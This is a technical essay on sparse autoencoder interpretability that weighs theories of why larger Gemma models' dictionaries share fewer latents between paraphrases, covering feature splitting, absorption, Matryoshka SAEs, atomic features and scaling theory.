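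| Finer wording | Steady or falls | Falls if the features depend on spelling, otherwise steady | Separated no more than paraphrases | Alters style, and sometimes answers that should stay the same | Decline at most settings, perhaps steeper in wide dictionaries | Steady |
| Degraded understanding | Steady or rises | Falls | Separated less clearly | Worsens output for the wording that activates the latent | Decline at most settings | Falls |
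| Fewer common latents | Falls | Falls | No change | No change with model size | May depend on L0 and the frequency penalty | Steady |
| SAE effect (instability) | Falls | Falls | Separated no more than paraphrases | Removing the direction affects both wordings alike | Decline varies greatly or disappears | Steady |
| Position and sample | Varies with token and layer | Varies with token and layer | Varies with token and layer | Varies with token and layer | Decline at most settings, but not at other tokens or with other sentences | Steady |

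A model that represents meaning poorly is less able to tell unrelated sentences apart, so degraded understanding could raise the random baseline, as the smallest Gemma model's results in Serbian illustrate. The falling baseline is therefore evidence against degraded understanding as the full explanation.

The two-script comparison counts against instability but is only weak evidence against finer wording. Features for slang or the passive voice might still activate when the alphabet changes, although a feature for a particular spelling can't. *A Universal Vibe?* found at least ten latents in one layer that were among the hundred best at distinguishing slang from literal use in each of three languages. Larger models could gain many features like these without changing the overlap between scripts.

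The clearest way to separate the finer-meaning explanation from the finer-wording one is to compare paraphrases with small changes of meaning that alter the same number of words. In "The drug sometimes causes headaches", replacing "sometimes" with "occasionally" barely affects the meaning, while replacing it with "often" makes a different claim, and both edits change one word. The finer-meaning explanation predicts that "often" will produce more separating latents than "occasionally", and that the gap will widen with model size. Under the finer-wording explanation, both numbers may grow but the gap should not.

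Karne's paraphrasing instructions for the follow-up study ruled out changes such as "sometimes" to "often" and "outbreak" to "epidemic". The finer-meaning explanation predicts a higher overlap for paraphrases made under this rule, and the overlap in the 27B model was higher than in March. But the dictionaries and sentence lengths also differed, so this is only weak support.

A change in output after ablating a latent doesn't show that the latent concerns meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the part of a sentence's vector that tracks meaning with the same part from another sentence. They measured the change in the model's next-token predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase and 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a different meaning on a related subject. But swapping the rest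 of the vector, which should mostly contain wording, also changed the predictions noticeably, even between paraphrases. An ablation test therefore needs to check which outputs change. Removing a latent for "often" should affect the answer to a question about how common the headaches are, while removing a latent for formality should affect the tone of the reply.

An unstable latent can also pass a naive ablation test. Suppose its threshold is 300 and its underlying values on two paraphrases are 301 and 299. JumpReLU turns these into 301 and 0, so subtracting the latent's contribution changes the first vector a lot and the second not at all. The latent then appears to represent a real difference between the sentences. Removing the whole direction from both vectors avoids this error. If the latent is unstable, both outputs should change by about the same amount, but if it is a narrow feature,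 the change should be largely confined to one output.

A decline that depends on dictionary width isn't necessarily an SAE effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) divides the latents of a wider dictionary into those that capture information missing from a narrower one and those that are finer versions of the narrower one's latents. If larger models have more fine distinctions, a narrow dictionary might miss them, and the decline would then appear only in wide ones. A decline only in narrow dictionaries would be much harder to reconcile with finer features of either kind.

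Accuracy at judging paraphrases is the least informative measure, because larger models tend to improve at such tasks for many reasons. A fall in accuracy would be strong evidence that understanding had degraded, but a rise would only slightly favour finer meaning. A comparison within one model would be more useful. If the latents that separate near-paraphrases reflect finer meaning, the model should detect a difference in meaning more often when more of these latents separate the two sentences, even among pairs that share the same number of words.

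## What theory says about scale, granularity and paraphrase

The overlap figures don't support any of the six explanations over the others, so it matters whether there are theoretical reasons to expect one of them. Some theories of how networks learn predict that larger models make finer distinctions. Another treats learning a language as learning to ignore the difference between synonyms, so models should represent paraphrases more similarly as they improve. Much of the conflict is about how much telling two wordings apart helps a model.

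### A longer tail of skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Well-trained models acquire quanta in order of usefulness, so a larger model should have everything a smaller one has, plus some rarer quanta.

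Suppose the $i$-th most common quantum helps on a fraction $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ of tokens. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has a loss (its average prediction error) above the minimum by an amount that depends on the quanta it lacks:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{i>n} p_i \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, and the excess loss falls as a power of model size, as it does in practice. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open language models. The largest of the five Gemma models has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it would have 100 times as many quanta. If the exponent were the same, the largest model's rarest quantum would be useful about 150 times less often than the smallest model's rarest, and its excess loss would be only about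 a third lower.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. Each task asked whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and the task frequencies followed a power law. Wider networks solved more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency. Individual tasks went from unsolved to solved at a certain size, while the average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia language models, however, the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, so if quanta exist, most predictions depend on many of them.

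*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Frequency may also not be the only thing that determines the order in which models learn skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that training repeatedly on the same text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text it is trained on.

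A rare quantum needn't be a fine distinction, which is the main difficulty in applying the quantization model to paraphrases. Rare knowledge can help a language model tell two paraphrases apart, such as knowing that "cram in" hints at a complaint, or recognize that they mean the same thing, such as knowing that "cardiomegaly" means an enlarged heart. Larger language models should have more of both kinds of knowledge, and the quantization model gives no reason to expect more of one than the other.

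### Broad distinctions before fine ones

A simpler theory links size directly to granularity. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied networks with only linear layers, because their learning can be solved exactly, and showed that these networks learn broad categories before narrow ones. Suppose a network has to learn which properties four living things have.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
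| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network learns the patterns in this table separately, starting with the strongest. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The pattern common to all four columns has a strength of √7, about 2.6. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of √3, about 1.7, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1. Learning time is roughly inversely proportional to strength, so the network takes about 1.7 times as long to learn to tell a canary from a salmon as to learn to tell an animal from a plant.

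A pattern's strength also determines whether a small network leaves it out. A network with only two hidden neurons does best by keeping the two strongest patterns, and it then gives canary and salmon identical vectors. A network with four hidden neurons can separate all four items, so in this example a larger network does make finer distinctions.

However, the example contains no synonyms. Suppose the table had another column for the canary under a second name, with the same properties. The contrast between the two names would have a strength of zero, and a network of any size would gain nothing by learning it. Language models aren't linear, but we can still ask whether the difference between two paraphrases matters for anything the model has to predict.

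### Room for more features

The small network above confuses canary and salmon because it has run out of dimensions. Superposition makes such a shortage less likely in a language model. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide an activation vector must be to hold $d$ features when at most $k$ are present at once. Besides assuming that features are directions, they required a linear measurement for each feature that recovers its strength to within a fixed error $\varepsilon$, whichever $k$ features are present. The necessary width $m$ lies between two bounds:

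$$\text{sufficient: } m = O(k^2 \log d), \qquad \text{necessary: } m = \Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ leave out constants that depend on $\varepsilon$. The proof that the first width suffices assigns each feature a random direction. In a wide enough space, any two of these directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$, so $k$ features together change a measurement by less than $\varepsilon$. For fixed $k$, the width grows with the logarithm of $d$, so doubling the width squares the number of features this construction can hold. Doubling $k$, the number of features present at once, requires about four times the width.

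The constants are large, though. With 50 features present and an allowed error of one half, the random construction needs about 440,000 dimensions to guarantee room for 65,536 features, which is worse than giving each feature its own dimension. But the guarantee covers the worst possible combination of features, and interference is usually much smaller. With 50 features of strength 1 and random directions in 5,000 dimensions, the typical measurement error is only about $\sqrt{50/5000} = 0.1$.

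Even so, a model with room for a feature may not have learned it. The theorem proves that suitable directions exist, not that training will produce them, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes dropped their less important features. Shi and colleagues describe networks that have enough dimensions for every feature but still contain neurons that respond to several, simply because of how the weights were initialized.

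A model also has to compute a feature before it can store it, and computing features takes more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a result for one family of logical functions in which a network of width $m$ can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ of them, although it could store exponentially many. Garg and colleagues note that the use of stored features is similarly limited, because the next layer can take only as many linear measurements as it has neurons. If the smallest Gemma model already has room for the difference between "seat" and "cram in", the extra room in the largest can't explain why only the largest would represent it.

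### Learning to ignore synonyms

The strongest theoretical case against finer separation comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Each text starts as a class label, which stands for its overall meaning. A rule replaces the label with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and so on. Every symbol has several equivalent replacements, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms. They chose the rules at random, but a version with invented rules is easy to follow by hand.

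| Symbol | Three equivalent ways to write it |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | ab, ac, bb |
| Class 2 | ba, ca, cc |
| a | de, df, ee |
| b | ef, fd, ff |
| c | dd, ed, fe |
| d | gh, gi, hi |
| e | gg, hh, ih |
| f | hg, ig, ii |

Starting from class 1, one possible text develops as follows:

$$\text{class 1} \;\to\; \text{b b} \;\to\; \text{fd ef} \;\to\; \text{ig gh hh ii}$$

The network receives only the eight letters at the end and has to predict the class from them. Replacing the final "ii" with "hg" changes both letters, but the text stays in class 1 because "ii" and "hg" are both ways to write f. Replacing "ii" with "ih" changes only one letter but changes the meaning more. Since "ih" is a way to write e, the second half now reads "ee", which means a, and "ba" belongs to class 2.

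Each class has 2,187 different texts, all paraphrases of one another. A network can learn them more quickly than by memorising them, because synonyms occur equally often within each class. After seeing enough examples, it can group pairs of letters that have matching statistics, treat each group as one symbol, and then repeat the process with the groups. A larger version with eight classes and eight synonyms per symbol has almost 17 million texts. The formula that Cagnetta and colleagues found for deep networks puts the number of training examples needed at about 4,100. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible texts.

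To test whether deep networks merge synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how far a layer's activations move when synonyms replace parts of a text, then divided this by the distance between the activations for two unrelated texts. This ratio, called synonymic sensitivity, is about 1 if a paraphrase changes the activations as much as switching to an unrelated text would, and 0 if it doesn't change them. It fell from near 1 to near 0 at about the amount of training data the network needed to learn the task.

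For Karne's overlaps, the equivalent ratio is 1 minus the normalised overlap. From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, this ratio falls in both Serbian scripts, as the theory would predict for models still learning a language, but rises in English. The comparison is loose because the results from Cagnetta and colleagues don't directly concern model size. They varied the amount of training data and made their networks wide enough that extra width no longer helped.

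Language models also predict the next token instead of assigning a class. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, extended the theory to predicting the last symbol of a text. That symbol depends on exactly which letters are nearby, but on distant letters only through what they stand for. In "ig gh hh ii", the last letter depends on the "i" next to it, on the e that "hh" stands for, and on the b that the first four letters stand for. Replacing "hh" with "gg", which also stands for e, would make no difference.

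With more training data, Cagnetta and Wyart's networks became insensitive to synonyms at deeper levels of the hierarchy. Under their theory, each further level requires 16 times as much data in a language with four synonyms per symbol. Karne probably measured representations at the full stop, which is some distance from much of the sentence. If natural language worked like the language in their theory, the representations of paraphrases at that token should therefore have become more alike as models improved.

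Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, brought this theory closer to the quantization model by making some synonyms much rarer than others. In a classification task, a wording ten times rarer took ten times as much data to learn. The quantization model's rare skills correspond here to rare wordings, and a model that learns another rare wording treats *more* pairs of texts alike. For next-token prediction, the uneven frequencies affected the details of the learning curve but not its overall slope.

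All these results assume perfect synonyms. In the Random Hierarchy Model, exchanging synonyms never affects the class, or the last symbol if they are far from it. No two symbols share a replacement either, so the language has no ambiguous words. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) offers a related theory of how networks learn meanings that don't depend on syntactic detail, but it too concerns a supervised task, and it relies on a proposed learning algorithm instead of a mathematical account of how networks train. Neither theory covers pairs such as "seat" and "cram in", which are only nearly equivalent.

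### When two wordings are worth separating

When a model is trained to predict the next token, separating two wordings reduces its loss only if different text tends to follow them. An example is the pair "Their buses seat 40 students each." and "Their buses cram in 40 students each." The probabilities below, for the first word of the next sentence, are invented.

| Next word | After "seat" | After "cram in" | One prediction for both |
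|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Tickets | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Any other word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a model merges the two sentences, it has to make the same prediction after both. When they are equally common, its best choice is the average, in the last column. The cost of merging is the average KL divergence from the true probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ to the merged prediction $\bar p$, weighted by how common each wording is:

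$$C = w_A\,\mathrm{KL}(p_A \,\|\, \bar p) + w_B\,\mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\|\, \bar p)$$

After "cram in", the divergence is $0.4\log_2(0.4/0.25) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.25) \approx 0.14$ bits (assuming the other words are equally likely after both sentences). The divergence is the same after "seat", so merging increases the expected loss by about 0.14 bits each time one of the sentences appears. If the two columns of true probabilities were identical, merging would not increase the loss.

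The added loss from merging the two phrases also depends on how often each occurs. If only one in a hundred of these sentences has "cram in", the best merged prediction is almost the same as the one for "seat", and the average added loss falls to about 0.006 bits. Averaged over all text, it is smaller still, because few sentences are about bus capacity. A small model can reduce its loss much more by learning something else, but a larger one that has already learned the more useful distinctions may learn this one too.

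This seems to me the best theoretical argument for Karne's suggestion, but it applies only to paraphrases with different continuations. When the continuations are the same, merging the paraphrases lets the model apply what it learns about the text after one wording to the text after the other. This advantage, which the cost formula leaves out, is why the networks trained on the Random Hierarchy Model need so few examples.

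Few real paraphrases probably have identical continuations, judging by the examples in *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages. It argues against the common assumption that a model should give paraphrases similar probabilities, because paraphrases often carry different amounts of information. For example, "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules, while "Can you play chess?" might also be about whether a board is available or whether playing would be socially acceptable. A reply such as "No, I left the board at home" therefore suits the second question much better than the first. Even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may not be exactly equivalent.

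A clumsy wording can be much less probable than a plain one, though, without changing the probability of what follows. But to predict which wording a writer will choose, a model has to track the writer's style in the preceding text. Style also tends to persist, so "cram in" makes other informal expressions more likely later. Next-token prediction therefore rewards finer features of both wording and meaning, and this argument doesn't establish which of them explains why a model separates near-paraphrases.

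### Invariance and separation in one model

A model can treat a pair of paraphrases differently in different layers. In the networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained, layers after the first became insensitive to swapping the lowest-level synonyms, and higher-level synonyms took correspondingly more layers. The early layers can't do this because a single linear step generally can't give all the synonyms of a symbol the same representation. A language model computes next-token probabilities from its last activation vector, so its final layers need to separate two wordings to the extent that their continuations differ. In theory, a larger model could therefore be more invariant to wording in its middle layers and also make finer distinctions near the end.

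The roughly flat overlap across layers in Karne's follow-up gives little sign of this, but the study covered only four layers per model, and opposite changes in different pairs may cancel out in an average. For example, a larger model might merge "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart" and separate "seat" from "cram in" at the same layer. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) provides other evidence that invariance grows with size. It found that texts with the same meaning have more similar effects on training in more capable models.

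Together, the theories suggest that as models grow, they should separate more of the paraphrases that have different continuations, beginning with those that are common and whose continuations differ most. They should also represent paraphrases with the same continuations more similarly, beginning with the common wordings. The average overlap could therefore rise or fall depending on which paraphrases a researcher chose, and Karne's 30 English pairs were not sorted by what is likely to follow them.

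## Whether wider dictionaries give finer features

If larger models separate more near-paraphrases, their dictionaries should contain narrower latents. But training a wider SAE on the same model also produces narrower latents. Such experiments show how much of a latent's granularity comes from the dictionary, though not what larger models learn. A comparison between models has to allow for the dictionary's effect.

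### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, according to *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). For example, a latent for mathematics in a narrow dictionary may split into separate latents for algebra and geometry in a wider dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues studied splitting with the task of naming a word's first letter, since the answers are easy to check. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, an earlier Google model, they found two latents for the letter L, one active on lowercase words and one on uppercase words. They trained a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split when an extra latent clearly improved the classifier. Splits were more common in dictionaries with fewer active latents per token.

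One cause of splitting is the penalty on active latents. Many SAEs use an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' values rather than the number of active latents. Suppose an SAE rebuilds an activation vector from two perpendicular directions of length 1, with strengths 3 and 4, which sum to 7. A single latent pointing straight at the vector would reduce the sum to 5, by Pythagoras. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses this kind of argument to show that, with unlimited width, one latent per data point is an optimal solution. Splitting under an L1 penalty therefore need not stop at the model's own features.

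At realistic widths, the number of features an SAE finds sometimes stops growing as its dictionary widens. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks that had learned three simple tasks, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. The SAEs had between half and sixteen times as many latents as the network had hidden neurons. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the number of features kept growing with the dictionary. At 0.1 or more it levelled off, though at 10 the SAE found no features.

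The same paper argues that differences between networks are meaningful if the dictionaries have identical settings, even though absolute counts are not. This supports Karne's decision to use one width for all five Gemma 3 models. But the networks in this test all had 64 hidden neurons, and a penalty that suits a 270M model may not suit a 27B one.

### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a latent in one of the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that seems to represent "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a simple classifier trained on the activation vectors detects the S.

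A different latent, active on variants of the word "short", supplies the missing letter. Its direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the rebuilt vector. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

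They called this feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general feature on inputs where both occur. It happens because it reduces the number of active latents. In their toy example, a general feature is present on 25% of inputs, and a specific feature is present on 5%, always with the general one. If each feature has its own latent, the two latents contribute an average of $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ active latents per input. If the specific latent's direction also includes the general feature, the general latent can stay inactive on that 5%, and the average falls to $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$. Reconstruction is perfect either way, and the SAE learned the solution with fewer active latents. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all of them correctly.

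Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues reported average rates of up to about 35%, with more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rates are probably higher, because the test counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

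*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and found that none was simply a narrower version of the general latent, because each responded to some inputs that the general latent did not. Each accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the general latent missed, so a researcher can't repair a general latent by finding a single latent that fires in its place.

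Both splitting and absorption can lower the overlap between paraphrases. Suppose a model has a feature for passenger capacity, present for both "seat" and "cram in", and a feature for overcrowding, present only for "cram in", and the two sentences share ten other latents. The overlap then depends on the dictionary.

| What the dictionary contains | Active on "seat" | Active on "cram in" | Jaccard overlap |
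|---|---|---|---|
| Only a broad latent | Capacity | Capacity | 11/11 = 1.00 |
| A latent for each feature | Capacity | Capacity and overcrowding | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| A split latent | Normal capacity | Excessive capacity | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| An absorbed latent | Capacity | Overcrowding | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The model is the same in every row. In the last row, the capacity latent separates the sentences even though the model represents capacity in both. Effects like these may explain why the overlaps fell when Karne used a dictionary of about 262,000 latents for the 27B model instead of one with 16,384.

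### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to protect general latents. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller dictionaries, each of which has to rebuild the activation vector on its own. In their version for Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 form the next, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of their errors:

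$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{M} = \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only.

An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows why this helps. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". An SAE with 1,000 latents had a separate latent for "Lily", and its general latent for female words wasn't active on that name. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general latent would normally be in one of the smaller dictionaries and the "Lily" latent only in a larger one. If the general latent were inactive on "Lily", the smaller dictionary would rebuild the vector for that name badly, because it would have no "Lily" latent to correct the error.

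With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 5% in the Matryoshka SAE and 49% in a comparable ordinary SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activation vectors (70% against 72%), and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues had expected reconstruction to be less accurate, since splitting and absorption are efficient ways to rebuild a vector from few latents.

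Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, so the dictionaries in Karne's study probably have less absorption than older ones. It is hard to say how much less, because Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption in only one layer of one model, and only for first letters. If the training reduces absorption more at some model sizes than others, absorption could still produce a trend in Karne's data.

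### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that a model has a fixed list of basic, or atomic, features and that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. According to their recovery principle, a small dictionary finds the most common atomic features, and a larger one keeps those and adds rarer ones. Widening the dictionary would then add features without splitting existing ones, contrary to the view that wider dictionaries break features into ever smaller pieces.

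They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for both. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need the invented word plus a second word meaning "no sidewalk". A separate word for "tree" would be enough by itself, so separate words are better for things that sometimes occur apart.

The formal version says that a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atomic feature $i$ if its frequency $p_i$ is large enough compared with the total frequency of all the features ranked below the $m$-th:

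$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$. If the frequencies fall as the inverse square of rank, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the condition holds for about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ features. Quadrupling the width therefore only doubles the number of features guaranteed to be recovered. In simulations, however, Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the condition guarantees.

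The theorem avoids endless splitting because its assumptions differ from those of the L1 argument. It limits how many latents can be active but doesn't reward using fewer. It also excludes dictionaries with nearly parallel directions, which rules out having a latent for every data point. Ordinary SAE training doesn't impose that second condition, so experiments are needed to determine whether real dictionaries behave as the theorem predicts.

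Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, used to search for and compare texts. They counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They also retrained some of the Gemini SAEs from a different random starting point, to see how many latents would match between SAEs of the same width.

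| Latents in the dictionary | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched after retraining at the same width, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries therefore had a match at every larger width. The lower figures for 32,768 latents are weaker evidence against the theory than they appear, because nearly half of those latents fail to match even when the width stays the same. By contrast, retraining the smallest Gemini dictionary preserves almost all of its latents, but about 40% of them have no lasting counterpart in the wider dictionaries, so some latents must appear reliably because the dictionary is small.

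Peng and colleagues call such latents molecules, meaning mixtures of several atomic features. For example, a feature for pets might have two narrower ones, for dogs and cats. If the dictionary has room for only one latent, the best choice is a mixture that is active on every pet. With room for two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With room for three, pets, dogs and cats can each have a separate latent. The general latent should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and later return.

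This pattern appeared for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini model. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words on which the general "a" latent was active.

| First two letters | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced a general "a" latent on most words starting with "a". The dictionary with 131,072 latents had latents for the two-letter beginnings as well as a general one that was active on nearly all the words.

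The number of active latents mattered even more than the width. The narrow dictionaries allowed 32 per text and the widest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every width they retested, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. If so, Chanin and colleagues could have found more absorption in wider dictionaries because those dictionaries still allowed too few for the features present. But the toy networks in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* showed splitting when the sparsity penalty was too weak, which lets more latents be active. The right setting apparently lies between these extremes, and Peng and colleagues leave open how to recognise it in practice.

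The choice of L0 could affect Karne's comparison. If a larger model represents more features at each token, an L0 that suits a smaller model would be too low for it. The larger model's dictionary would then have more splitting and absorption, and paraphrases would share fewer of its latents, even if the model's own features were no narrower.

These results come from embedding models, though, and the disputed claim is about language models. An embedding model is supposed to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so encoding the difference between "seat" and "cram in" may be less useful for its task. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal vectors of language models next. They also speculate that different models share one list of atomic features and that larger models learn more of it. This would be close to Karne's suggestion if the rarer features include fine distinctions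 between paraphrases, but Peng and colleagues have not tested their speculation by comparing models of different sizes.

### Why the average latent can't become narrower

Peng and colleagues found that wider dictionaries had about as many broad latents as narrower ones, plus a longer tail of narrow latents. Ordinary clustering, which puts each text in exactly one group, behaved differently: all the groups shrank as their number grew. This fits the recovery principle, but as they point out, the longer tail partly follows from the settings. If an average of $L_0$ latents are active on each token, and the dictionary has $M$ latents, the average latent is active on a fraction

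$$\bar{p} = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

of the tokens. Going from 4,096 latents with 32 active to 131,072 with 128 active lowers this average from 0.78% to 0.10%, whatever the model contains.

The same equation applies to Karne's study, which used the same dictionary width and similar L0 targets for all five models. With 50 of 65,536 latents active per token, the average latent is active on 0.076% of tokens in both the 270M and 27B models. If narrow means active on fewer tokens, the larger model's latents can't be narrower on average, though activity can be distributed differently among them.

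That distribution strongly affects the random baseline. Two randomly chosen tokens share an average of $\sum_i p_i^2$ latents, where $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. A few very common latents can dominate this sum. The falling baseline therefore suggests that the larger models' dictionaries have fewer common latents, unless the cause is something peculiar to sentence endings. If the average number of active latents per token is fixed, the remaining latents have to be active slightly *more* often. A falling overlap therefore can't, by itself, show that latents have generally become narrower. Frequency is also only a rough guide to granularity, since a latent for a subtle nuance could be active in many contexts.

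### Continuous features

A dictionary may divide one continuous property among many latents, which is called tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, illustrate this by training SAEs of different widths to reconstruct points on a circle. Each latent became active on one arc of the circle, and the arcs were shorter when there were more latents. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents, although the data contained only one feature.

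Tiling can use up latents that could otherwise represent rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled the trade-off by assuming that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that using $n$ latents for a feature lowers its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that a dictionary of $N$ latents discovers grows as

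$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents capture only about five times as many features. Even one continuous feature can greatly reduce the number captured. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured 3 million features.

Real dictionaries may not waste latents this way. The circle had a fixed radius, so the feature always had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. If thousands of latents represented a single continuous feature, they should have nearly identical directions, but few latents in the Gemma 2 dictionaries they examined had such close neighbours.

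SAEs do seem to show a milder form of tiling. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B spread continuous features over many latents, each active on only part of the feature's range. This is consistent with the evidence from Gemma 2, because a feature can be divided among a few dozen latents without any two of them being nearly parallel.

How full a bus is might be a continuous feature of this kind. "Seat", "pack in" and "cram in" would then be points on one scale, and a dictionary with more latents for that scale would be more likely to separate neighbouring points. A larger model might also put the points further apart, which would be a finer distinction in the model. Either change could increase the number of latents that separate the two sentences, so that number doesn't show which one occurred. A better test would measure the distance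 between the two sentences' activation vectors.

### How many latents affect the output

Narrow latents are more interesting if they affect what the model writes. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared the number of latents that are ever noticeably active with the number that influence the output. They used seven dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with similar L0 and widths from 16,384 to 1,048,576. Rather than ablate every latent, they estimated each one's influence by multiplying its value by the rate at which the output changes with that value, then averaging over a set of texts.

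| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64-fold |
| Latents active on more than 1 in 10,000 tokens | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6-fold |
| Latents above the influence threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35-fold |

Most of the added latents therefore had little measured influence, so a new latent isn't necessarily a distinction that the model uses. The new latents may still be useful, because the method is biased against narrow ones. A latent with a large effect on one text in 200 can have the same average influence as one with a tiny effect on all of them. Splitting an influential latent can also hide its influence, because each half may fall below the threshold. Sarkar and Deka suggest that splitting explains why the count first fell, from 328 to 171 at 65,536 latents, but they couldn't test this properly.

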